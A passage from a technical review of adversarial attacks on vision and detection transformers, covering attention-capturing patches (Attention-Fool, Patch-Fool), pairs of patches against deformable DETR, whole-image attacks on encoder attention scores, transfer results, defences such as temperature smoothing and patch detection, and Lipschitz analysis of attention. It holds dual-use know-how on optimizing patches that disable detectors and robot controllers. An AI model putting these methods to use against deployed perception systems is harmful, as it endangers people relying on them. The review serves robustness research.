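Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, avoids the small derivatives by raising the scores before softmax. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the attacker maximizes

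$$\mathcal{L}^{hl}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}B^{hl}_{j i^*},\qquad B^{hl}=\frac{Q^{hl}(K^{hl})^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $i^*$ is the token under the patch. The average of these scores is proportional to the dot product of the attacked key with the average query, so the loss pushes the key towards the centre of the query cluster.

The attack combines the losses from different heads and layers with a smooth maximum, $\log\sum e^{\mathcal{L}}$, which concentrates on the heads and layers that are easiest to capture. It also rescales the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1. Without this rescaling, the attack barely worked, and ViT-B kept 81.6% accuracy. One variant of the loss includes only the class token's query. The attacker adds either version to the ordinary classification loss.

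Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. They placed a 16 × 16 pixel patch exactly over one token in the top-left corner and optimized its pixels over 250 steps with full access to the model. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients to keep the attack's direction consistent. The added loss is the class-token variant. The last model listed takes larger images.

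| Model | No attack | Corner, ordinary loss | Corner, attention loss added | Centre, ordinary loss | Centre, attention loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 49.0 | – | 31.1 | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 | 20.9 | 11.7 |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel input | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from the ordinary loss. Adding the attention loss made more difference when PGD had no momentum, lowering ViT-B's accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%. Better optimization can therefore make up for much of the gradients' weakness, and the attention loss alone does not explain the final 0.1%.

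ResNet-50 lost another 18 points when the patch moved to the centre, but most of the transformers changed little. The 384-pixel DeiT-B was less robust than ResNet-50 with the patch in the corner but more robust with it in the centre. This comparison favours DeiT-B, because the patch covers only 0.17% of its larger input. The models were also trained differently, so the table can't isolate the effect of attention on robustness.

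The attention loss was much less useful when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. On ViT-B, it raised the targeted success rate only from 42.7% to 43.6% with momentum, and lowered the rate from 30.0% to 19.5% without momentum. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the two losses need different relative weights in targeted attacks. Another possible reason is that diverting attention from the object is enough to cause some error, while producing a particular label also requires the patch to contribute the right values.

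### One token in a detection transformer

Lovisotto and colleagues also attacked DETR, a detection transformer in which a ResNet backbone produces a grid of features and an attention encoder treats each cell as a token. An image has at least 625 tokens, or 2,500 in versions with a finer grid. The extra tokens add little protection. If all $n$ tokens start with equal scores, one token's score must rise by $\ln(n-1)$ to take half the attention, so quadrupling the number of tokens increases the required rise by only 1.4.

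The experiment placed a patch near the top-left corner of 100 COCO images and ran PGD for 1,000 steps to make DETR label every object as background. The attention loss covered only the first encoder layer and one target token. The scores exclude boxes that lay mostly on the patch, so they reflect detection in the rest of the image. The table gives mAP for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, which covers less than 0.64% of the image.

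| Backbone | No attack | Ordinary loss | Both losses | Attention loss only | Both losses, clean token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 | 51.85 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 | 52.92 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 | 48.85 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 | 56.61 |

The attention loss alone lowered mAP to 2.05 on the ResNet-101 version, although it did not use labels or boxes. With smaller patches and a ResNet-50 backbone, it was sometimes no better than the ordinary loss.

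The last column gives the best evidence that attention caused these failures. Lovisotto and colleagues computed the attacked image's tokens, replaced only the target token with its clean version, and ran the rest of the detector. This recovered most of the lost mAP. A single token among hundreds could hardly do so much damage unless the others gave it a large attention weight. Under the ordinary loss, restoring the same token barely helped, and the ResNet-101 version still scored only 33.35. Xu and colleagues didn't run a comparable test for the attention maps that shifted in their question-answering models.

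Attention is therefore a new target in DETR, and attacking it can be more effective than attacking the detector's output directly. The experiment doesn't include a convolutional detector with the same backbone, so it doesn't measure how robust DETR would be without attention. Some later attacks on detection transformers, such as the one in *Corrupting Attention* (2026), make small changes across the whole image instead of using a patch.

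### When the ranking reverses

At about the same time, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked in *Patch-Fool* which kinds of perturbation make transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks. Their attack places the patch over the token that receives the most attention in the fifth layer. It then changes the patch to raise both the ordinary loss and the attention weights on that token, removing the part of the attention gradient that conflicts with the gradient of the ordinary loss. Adding the two losses without this step weakened the attack, leaving DeiT-B with 63.46% accuracy, compared with 22.12% under the ordinary loss alone. With the step, accuracy fell to 18.95%.

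Patch-Fool raises attention weights after softmax, where the gradients can be small. Lovisotto and colleagues tested its loss using PGD with momentum and a fixed patch location. DeiT-B kept 52.9% accuracy, compared with 16.8% under the ordinary loss, which supports their argument for attacking the attention scores before softmax instead. But they did not test the original Patch-Fool, which chooses the patch location and uses a different optimizer.

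Fu and colleagues also varied how much the attacker could change each pixel value in the patch. They compared DeiT-S, a smaller transformer, with ResNet-50 on 2,500 ImageNet images. The table gives robust accuracy with one attacked patch.

| Largest change to a pixel value | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83 | 51.16 |
| 32/255 | 45.83 | 35.18 |
| 128/255 | 14.50 | 24.64 |
| No limit | 6.25 | 24.00 |

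The transformer was more robust than the ResNet when the attacker could make only small changes to the patch, but much less robust when the attacker could change it freely. The comparison also depended on whether the changed pixels were all in one patch. When Fu and colleagues let the attacker change 0.5% of the pixels, all within one patch, DeiT-S scored 7.89% and ResNet-50 scored 24.00%. When the attacker could change the same number of pixels anywhere in the image, DeiT-S scored 3.57% and ResNet-50 scored 0.16%.

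The softmax formula suggests why. A small increase in a token's score has little effect on its attention weight, but a large increase can give that token most of the attention. Concentrating strong changes in one patch could produce such an increase because it moves a single key far, rather than moving many keys slightly. Fu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

Model size also matters. With the ordinary loss and one freely chosen patch in the best location for each model, DeiT-B and ResNet-152 had almost equal robust accuracy, at 22.12% and 22.64%. With two patches, DeiT-B, the transformer, was clearly less robust, at 1.32% against 7.41% for ResNet-152.

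### Natural damage and deliberate patches

These comparisons used official versions of the models, which were trained differently. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, instead trained ResNet-50 with the same settings as DeiT-small (another name for DeiT-S), and ResNet-18 with the same settings as DeiT-tiny. The models in each pair are similar in size and accuracy. Gu and colleagues either damaged randomly chosen patches with 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as noise and blur, or let an attacker choose the patches' content. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified, among those that both models in a pair had originally classified correctly.

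| Changed patches, out of 196 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 96, natural corruption | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| 196, natural corruption | 49.8 | 38.9 |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6 | 61.5 |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3 | 95.4 |

The transformer handled natural corruption better and adversarial patches worse, and attention could explain both results. If corruption makes an image patch's key match the queries poorly, that patch loses influence. In the example with 197 tokens, lowering one score by 3 reduces the token's weight from 0.5% to about 0.03%, whereas a plain average would still give it 0.5%. An attacker can increase a patch's influence by searching for content that makes its key match the queries unusually well, whereas ordinary noise and blur are not optimized for that effect.

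Attention maps supported this account. DeiT gave less weight to naturally corrupted patches on the main object, while adversarial patches attracted attention. But the main attention often remained on the object, and the adversarial patch accounted for only 1.98% of the total gradient in DeiT-small, compared with 0.42% in ResNet-50. A patch covers about 0.5% of the image, so its share of the gradient in DeiT-small was about four times its share of the area. Small softmax gradients may make this measure too low, but it does not show the near-total capture in the worked example.

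Comparing architectures provides stronger evidence. MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches as a ViT does, but combines them with learned weights that do not depend on the image. One adversarial patch fooled it 31.36% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50 and half as often as DeiT-small. So cutting an image into patches does not by itself seem to cause the weakness. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to local windows, were also about as robust as the convolutional networks. However, these models differ in size and other details, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of attention.

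Gu and colleagues found that weak patches fool transformers more easily than ResNets, but Fu and colleagues found the opposite. With a budget of 8/255, Gu and colleagues fooled the transformer DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. With the same budget in Fu and colleagues' experiment, DeiT-tiny lost about 20% of its original accuracy and ResNet-18 lost about 37%. Training may explain the difference, since only Gu and colleagues trained the two models the same way. Patch location is another likely reason, because Fu and colleagues attacked ResNets where their output was most sensitive, while Gu and colleagues averaged over patch positions. ResNets were easiest to fool near the centre, even when the main object was in a corner, but transformers were about equally vulnerable everywhere.

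The finding that transformers ignore natural damage does not always hold. Guo, Stutz and Schiele report in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions* (2023) that covering about 10% of patches with random noise severely reduced accuracy and greatly disturbed attention. They also found, in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023), that many tokens attend to the same few others, and that Gaussian noise can completely change which tokens receive this attention.

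The findings are partly compatible because Guo and colleagues measured how much noise hurts a transformer, while Gu and colleagues compared the effect of corruption on a transformer and a comparable ResNet. The severe drops at 10% are still hard to reconcile with DeiT-small's error of 1.8% when 32 patches, or 16%, were corrupted. Gu and colleagues averaged over 15 corruptions, many of which may be milder than replacing a patch with noise. Transformers may well ignore damaged patches better than ResNets on average, but not reliably.

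### Patches that do not line up with the grid

In most of these experiments, the adversarial patch exactly covers one or more of the transformer's input patches. A printed sticker would rarely line up so well. When Gu and colleagues moved a finished adversarial patch 16 pixels in one direction, so that it exactly covered a neighbouring input patch, it still fooled DeiT-tiny on 29.15% of images. When they moved it by one pixel, it fooled the model on 2.54%.

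Attackers can design patches to tolerate misalignment, just as the printed attacks on stop signs were designed to tolerate changes in position. Gu and colleagues optimized patches at random locations, where a patch could overlap several tokens. The success rate against DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, but was still higher than against ResNet-50. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) addresses the same problem. Patches can also work without explicitly targeting attention. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, found that techniques for making patches against convolutional networks also worked on transformers, and that pretraining strongly affected each model's resistance.

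Attention capture has since appeared in robots. The attack in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimizes a patch over random placements to increase the attention directed to it from words relevant to the robot's action. *DRIFT* (2026) measures the effect in a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. In a clean image, 1.7% of the visual attention from the word "bowl" went to the region where the patch would be placed, which covers 3.5% of the image tokens. With the patch in place, that share rose to 28–33% over the first three steps of a failed attempt, and the robot closed its gripper without approaching the bowl. These figures come from one attempt, and the shift in attention may not have caused the failure by itself.

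Targeting attention, as Attention-Fool does, may be less useful when the attacker lacks access to the model. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) made attacks transfer better between transformers by ignoring the gradients through attention. This may have worked because the details of attention vary more between models than the features do.

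### Smoothing attention or finding the patch

Gu and colleagues' remedy is to divide every score by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before softmax:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 2, a score advantage of 9.9 gives one token 42% of the attention instead of 99%, and an advantage of 5.3 gives it 7% instead of half. Gu and colleagues found that smoothing made transformers more robust to adversarial patches, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. It helped Swin only slightly, as expected if a single patch already has limited influence there. *PatchGuard* (2025) similarly argues that attention is easier to attack when it depends on only a few tokens.

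A higher temperature makes it harder for a patch to capture attention but does not prevent it. At a temperature of 2, an attacker can still get 99% of the attention by raising the score by 19.8 instead of 9.9. A higher temperature also weakens the model's ability to ignore irrelevant or damaged patches. More thorough defences change the attention formula so that no token can dominate, or train the model on attacks. In Fu and colleagues' tests, adversarial training narrowed the gap between DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 under a single patch to one percentage point.

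A defender can also look for the patch's tokens. *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that attention-based patches are active in only a few layers, and presents a defence that detects more than 95% of them. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares the distribution of each token's features with that of clean tokens and randomly transforms the most unusual ones. Transforming enough tokens to cover half of the patch disabled it. Accuracy stayed within 2 to 3 percentage points of the clean level on two transformers and four patch attacks.

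None of the four attacks was designed to capture attention. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that random transformations would make an adaptive attack very difficult, but an attacker could instead try to avoid detection with a patch whose tokens match the queries and still have ordinary statistics. That restriction might weaken the patch. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of Zmask and Jedi, patches were weaker when they had to avoid unusual activations or disordered pixels.

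## Attacks on attention inside detection transformers

Lovisotto and colleagues disabled DETR with a patch that drew most of the attention to a single token. Some later attacks target the same attention layers with faint changes spread over the whole image. Others use pairs of patches against newer detectors in which one token cannot draw attention from every query. In *Corrupting Attention* (2026), Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues lowered the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone (DETR-R50) from 42.1 to 0.97, and concluded that the weakness lies in attention itself. But their attack also changes the backbone's features, and their experiments do not separate the effect of that change from the effect on attention.

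### From features to boxes

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that predicts all its boxes at once. Its encoder applies six layers of attention to the backbone's feature grid. Its decoder then processes a fixed number of object queries, learned vectors that *MDETR* (2021) likens to slots for the model to fill with objects. In each decoder layer, the queries attend to one another and then to the encoder's output. Small networks then turn each query into a box and a label, which can be "no object".

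Suppose a photograph contains one stop sign and two queries both place a box around it. During training, a matching procedure pairs the sign with only one of them, and the loss trains the other to output "no object". *Group DETR* (2022) credits this one-to-one matching and the attention among queries with making a separate duplicate-removal step unnecessary.

DETR therefore has no proposal network to attack and no duplicate-removal step to flood with boxes. However, its "no object" label serves the same purpose as a low objectness score, so an attacker can hide objects by raising that label's probability. An attacker can also still target the class labels and box coordinates. The attention layers in the encoder and decoder are additional targets, and *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) describes a patch attack on both.

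### Reading a few locations instead of all of them

In DETR's encoder, every token compares its query with every key, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. To reduce this cost, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, let each token read only a few sampling points around a reference position. For one attention head, the output for token $q$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{qk}\,W\,x(p_q+\Delta p_{qk}),$$

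where $x(p)$ is the feature at position $p$, $p_q$ is the token's reference position, $\Delta p_{qk}$ is the offset to sampling point $k$, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The weights $A_{qk}$ sum to one over the $K$ points, of which there may be only four. The model computes both the offsets and the weights from the token's own features, without comparing queries and keys.

This kind of attention does not use keys, so a patch cannot capture it by producing a key that matches the queries. Few tokens read any given location. If 625 tokens each read four locations, an average of four tokens read each location, so a patch there directly affects about four outputs instead of 625. Real detectors have several heads and feature grids, which raises the number, but most tokens still read nothing from the patch.

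### Patches that work in pairs

An attacker can instead change where the tokens read. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, combined a source patch, which redirects the sampling points, with a target patch, which supplies harmful content at the place where the points arrive. In simplified form, the source patch minimizes

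$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q,k}\Big[\|p_q+\Delta p_{qk}-t\|^2-s_{qk}\Big],$$

where $t$ is the location of the target patch, $s_{qk}$ is the score of a sampling point before softmax, and $N$ is the number of points. The distance term moves the points towards the target. The score term probably adds less, because raising all of a token's scores equally leaves its attention weights unchanged. The attacker optimizes the target patch separately, to raise the detector's training loss.

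Alam and colleagues computed the patches on 360 COCO images and tested them on 40 others. In 768 × 768-pixel images, patches covering less than 0.4% of the area lowered Deformable DETR's average precision to 0. An attack adapted mainly from Lovisotto and colleagues' Attention-Fool did little damage even with the largest patches.

Redirecting the sampling points without using the detector's loss also did substantial damage, though it took larger or more patches. The sampling locations are therefore a new target. A single patch that drew the points to itself and raised the detector's loss also reached 0, so two patches weren't necessary. Alam and colleagues did not test a patch that only raised the detector's loss, so it is unclear how much the redirection added.

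Separate patches may be more useful against systems with several cameras. Alam and colleagues attacked MVDeTr, which combines seven views of the same scene and lets tokens in one view attend to tokens in the others. Patches covering about 0.1% of the total view area reduced its detection accuracy to 0. The attack also worked when the source and target patches were in different cameras' views.

### An attack with its own attention map

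Attacks that change every pixel slightly do not need to redirect attention on purpose. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, presented one called AFOG. The "attention" in the title belongs to the attack, which learns a map $M$ of the image's most sensitive pixels along with the perturbation $P$. The altered image is

$$\Pi_\epsilon(x+M\odot P),$$

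where $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the total change within the budget. Both $M$ and $P$ follow the gradient of a loss on the detector's boxes and labels. The objective never refers to the detector's attention weights.

With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, AFOG lowered DETR-R50's mAP from 42.1 to 4.1. It lowered the Swin-L version of DINO, a later detection transformer with deformable attention, from 56.8 to 7.3. Learning the map made the attack 15.1% more effective on average across twelve detection transformers. AFOG-V, a variant that hides objects much like Chow and colleagues' vanishing attack, did more damage than standard AFOG on eleven of the twelve.

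Yahn and colleagues also visualized DETR's attention during the attack. In the clean image, a token on an elephant attended to the rest of the elephant, but this pattern had disappeared by the eighth step of the attack. In two images on which the attack failed, the attention patterns remained. Attention patterns were lost when detection failed in these examples, but this does not show that one caused the other.

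### Corrupting the encoder's scores

Jayasundara and colleagues made the attention scores the objective. Their attack first runs the detector on the clean image and selects the tokens inside every box with a confidence above 0.5. It records how strongly each of these tokens attends to every other token in the last encoder layer, and replaces the recorded scores with a corrupted version. PGD then searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimizes

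$$\frac{1}{H\,|O|\,S}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t\in O}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big(Z^{h}_{ts}(x+\delta)-Z^{*h}_{ts}\Big)^2 ,$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $O$ is the set of selected tokens, $S$ is the number of tokens in the image, $Z^h_{ts}$ is the score that token $t$ gives token $s$ before softmax, and $Z^*$ is the corrupted version. Once the attack has selected the tokens, it makes no further use of the detector's boxes or labels.

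Jayasundara and colleagues tried four kinds of corruption. Dispersion makes all the scores equal, re-ranking reverses their order, and permutation shuffles them. Peak suppression gives the highest score to the token that originally had the lowest, and the minimum to all the others. The table shows each one applied to a token with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and gives the mAP after a real attack with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps.

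| Corruption | Example scores | Resulting weights | DETR-R50 | DINO, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise in the image | – | – | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Dispersion | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking | 0, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak suppression | 0, 0, 2 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Permutation | 1, 0, 2 | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 | 2.58 | 9.22 |

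Attacking the weights after softmax was less effective, leaving DETR-R50 at 7.96 with dispersion and 7.45 with re-ranking. This fits Lovisotto and colleagues' finding that softmax weakens the gradients through attention. On DETR-R50, the attack on the scores did more damage with a quarter of the budget or half the steps than AFOG did with the full budget and all the steps.

The advantage is less clear on DINO. Jayasundara and colleagues compared dispersion with the standard AFOG on eight detectors, and dispersion did better on seven. But they left out AFOG-V, which Yahn and colleagues had tested on the same models with the same budget and number of steps.

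| Detector and backbone | No attack | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
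| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

AFOG-V attacks only the detector's output, yet it did more damage than dispersion on all six versions of DINO. Re-ranking beat AFOG-V on the Swin-L version, at 1.44 against 2.4, but Jayasundara and colleagues report no re-ranking results for the other five. The evidence that attention is an unusually good target therefore comes mainly from the two DETR models.

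### Transfer within the family and beyond it

If detection transformers share a weakness, attacks computed on one should work on the others. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, tested this on four versions of DETR, which used ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 with a standard or finer feature grid. They measured transfer by dividing the points the target model lost by the points lost by the model used to compute the attack.

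Ten-step PGD attacks on the class labels, with a limit of 10/255, transferred between versions of DETR on COCO at rates of 94% to 109%. Images altered to fool DETR-R50 lowered the score of the finer-grid ResNet-101 version from 44.9 to about 9.4, while a direct attack lowered it to 9.0. The attacks transferred only about half as well to Faster R-CNN, even though it also had a ResNet-50 backbone.

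On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, transfer to Faster R-CNN was 78% to 86%. The contrast is smaller than it seems, because Faster R-CNN had a higher clean score on KITTI and so could lose more points. The images made for DETR-R50 roughly halved Faster R-CNN's score, from 55.3 to about 29.

Attacks also transfer poorly in the other direction, from Faster R-CNN to detection transformers. In results that Yahn and colleagues collected, DAG, which targets Faster R-CNN's proposals, left DETR-R50 at 28.6 and the Swin-L version of DINO at 50.7, despite a budget of about 16/255.

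Under these attacks, two versions of DETR with different backbones had more in common than DETR-R50 and a Faster R-CNN with the same backbone design. This is some of the better evidence that detection transformers have a weakness of their own. But the versions of DETR also share a loss function and a training recipe, so the weakness may not come from attention.

Transfer between DETR and DINO suggests that much of the damage does not depend on one attention formula. When Jayasundara and colleagues computed a dispersion attack on DETR-R50 and applied it to DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone, DINO's score fell from 49.2 to 12.19, even though its encoder does not compute the query-key scores that the attack was designed to corrupt. When attacks were computed on DINO and applied to DETR-R50, dispersion left DETR-R50 at 12.35 and AFOG left it at 13.20, so aiming at attention made little difference.

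### Whether attention is the cause

Jayasundara and colleagues argue that the weakness must lie in the structure of attention, because four very different corruptions disabled the detectors while random noise did not. Random noise is a weak comparison because it isn't optimized to do damage. A more informative comparison would use the same budget to push the backbone's features for the same tokens away from their clean values. If that disabled the detectors equally well, the four corruptions might simply be four ways of disturbing the features.

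The attack can change the attention scores only by changing the features from which the encoder computes them. Let $U$ be the tokens that enter an attention layer, $A$ the attention weights, $V$ the values and $W_O$ the matrix that projects the result. Leaving out normalization, the output is $H=U+AVW_O$. When the pixels change, the output changes by

$$\Delta H=\Delta U+\big(A\,\Delta V+\Delta A\,V+\Delta A\,\Delta V\big)W_O .$$

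Only the terms with $\Delta A$ involve changed attention weights, so the changes in $U$ and $V$ could ruin detection even if the weights stayed fixed.

Some results suggest that changes other than those to the attention weights contribute a lot. When Jayasundara and colleagues aimed dispersion at the first encoder layer instead of the last, DETR-R50's mAP still fell to 3.60. The tokens entering that layer come straight from the backbone, so the attack must have changed the backbone's output substantially. In DINO, dispersion only equalizes the weights of a few sampling points, yet mAP fell from 56.8 to 4.73. Equal weights would be unlikely to cause that drop if the points stayed on or near the object and their features were intact, so the perturbation probably changed the features, the sampling locations or both.

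Undefended detectors without attention also fail under attack, and AFOG lowered YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN to below 3 mAP. None of the detection transformers in these attacks were adversarially trained. Li and colleagues' adversarially trained DN-DETR was about as robust as convolutional detectors with the same backbone, but they attacked it using ordinary losses on its output, which may not fully exploit its attention. Running the attack on encoder scores against their DN-DETR would show whether adversarially training the whole detector also protects its attention.

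### Holding the attention weights fixed

A direct test would be to record the encoder's attention weights on the clean image, then substitute them in every encoder layer while running the detector on the attacked image. If DETR-R50 recovered from 0.97 to nearly 42.1, the attack would depend on changing the weights. If it stayed near 1, the damaged features would be enough to explain the failure. In DINO, the test would also have to restore the sampling locations. Imposing the corrupted weights on a clean image would show whether they alone can disable the detector.

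No one appears to have published either test on a detection transformer, and Jayasundara and colleagues leave the cause of the vulnerability to future work. Lovisotto and colleagues did restore a single clean token in DETR, which recovered most of the mAP lost to their patch. That test suits an attack that works through one token, but perturbing the whole image changes every token.

The nearest equivalent comes from robotics. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that predict how a scene will change and use the prediction to control a robot. Their patch covered about 6.5% of the input and lowered one model's success rate on 40 simulated tasks from 97.65% to 0%. They then ran the image encoder on patched images, replacing either the weights or the values in its attention layer with those from clean images. With either replacement, about 33% of the change in the encoder's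 output and 32% of the change in the robot's actions remained. Neither replacement had much effect on the changes caused by a random patch.

Restoring the weights and restoring the values each removed about two thirds of the change. These shares add up to more than the whole because a token's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. Suppose an attack raises a token's weight from 0.01 to 0.9 and its value from 1 to 100, so that its contribution rises from 0.01 to 90. Restoring the weight reduces the contribution to 1, and restoring the value reduces it to 0.9, so either repair removes almost all the damage. A large recovery from restoring the weights would therefore show that the attack needs changed weights, but not that changed weights are enough.

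The robot result also doesn't apply directly to the attack on encoder scores. A patch changes one part of the image, so its effect has to spread to reach the rest. In the robot's encoder, less than 1% of the change was outside the patch area before the attention layer, compared with about 71% after it. A perturbation that covers the whole image reaches every token through the backbone, so it depends less on attention to spread.

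A similar experiment on language models recovered much less. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) restored clean attention outputs, which undid 28.4% of the damage from changing the direction of a model's internal vectors and 15.2% of the damage from changing their length. Restoring these outputs is less specific than restoring the attention weights alone, because the outputs also include the values and feed the later layers.

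Recomputing the attack with the attention weights fixed would also be useful for a detection transformer, as in the test suggested for the question-answering models. An attack computed on the normal detector may rely on changed attention only because that was the easiest way to fool it.

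## Changing the attention formula

If attention makes a model easier to fool, the cause could be attention in general or the particular formula that turns queries and keys into weights. The standard dot-product formula doesn't limit how sharply its output can change when its input changes, but at least one alternative does. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) found that a variant called differential attention made shallow models easier to attack. But two other variants, QUEST and elliptical attention, raised a small vision transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack by at most two percentage points.

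### How sharply attention can respond

A Lipschitz constant is the most that a function's output can move per unit of change in its input. Formally, it is the smallest $K$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. The function $3x$ has a constant of 3, while $x^2$ has no finite constant because its slope grows without limit.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no finite constant either. In their simplest case, each of $N$ tokens is a single number, and the output for token $i$ is

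$$f_i=\sum_j a_{ij}x_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{c\,x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{c\,x_i x_k}},$$

where $c$ is the product of the query and key weights. If $x_i=0$, all its scores are zero and every token gets the same weight. The derivative at that point is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{N}+c\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N).$$

The first term is the token's direct contribution to its own output, and the second comes from the change in the attention weights. The second term has no upper limit because the tokens can be arbitrarily spread out.

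Suppose $c=1$ and the tokens are 0, 10 and −10. Raising the first token by 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 0.67. With tokens 0, 100 and −100, the same change moves it from 0 to 57.5. Using several heads doesn't help. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the sensitivity of multi-head attention is also unbounded on arbitrary inputs.

Kim and colleagues also designed a formula that has a finite constant for any given number of tokens. It scores each pair by the negative squared distance between query and key, and uses the same projection for both. With the tokens 0, 100 and −100, the two distant tokens get almost no weight in the first token's output, so raising the first token by 0.01 moves its output by only 0.01. The unlimited response therefore comes from the dot-product formula, not from attention in general. Kim and colleagues tested the new formula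 on language modelling but not on attacked images.

### Why the worst case is a poor guide

In a real transformer, normalization layers keep the tokens bounded by rescaling them before each attention step. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that when the tokens stay within a fixed radius, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant that grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens.

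A perturbation grows this way when many tokens attend mostly to the same one, as they do with a successful patch. Suppose all 197 tokens of a ViT give nearly all their attention to one token. Moving that token's value vector by one unit then moves each of the 197 outputs by about one unit, so the output as a whole moves by about $\sqrt{197}$, or 14. If all the tokens are identical, attention doesn't magnify a perturbation, leaving aside the effect of the value projection.

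Attention is usually less sensitive on ordinary inputs than in the worst case. When Castin and colleagues ran real text through the language model BERT, the constant measured around each input grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, compared with $\sqrt n$ on inputs they had built to be sensitive. Quadrupling the number of tokens raised the constant by a factor of about 1.4 on real text and 2 on the constructed inputs. In a trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than both rates, apparently because longer texts also had larger token vectors.

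An infinite Lipschitz constant does not by itself mean that a model has low robust accuracy. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by a score of $m$, and this lead can shrink by at most $L$ per unit of input change. No perturbation smaller than $m/L$ can change the label. If $L$ is infinite, this guarantee disappears, but there may still be no small perturbation that fools the model. The model's scores may change that sharply only on inputs unlike any photograph, or in a direction that does not affect the label.

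A finite Lipschitz constant offers little protection if it is large. Standard convolutional classifiers have finite constants, no larger than the product of their layers' constants, but without defenses they lose almost all their accuracy under attack.

### Subtracting a second attention map

Differential attention computes two attention maps, $A_1$ and $A_2$, from separate queries and keys, and outputs

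$$(A_1-\lambda A_2)V,$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight that usually starts at 0.8 and changes during training. The aim is to cancel the attention that both maps give to irrelevant tokens. Suppose the first map gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With $\lambda=0.8$, the combined weights are 0.2, 0 and 0, so only the first token still contributes.

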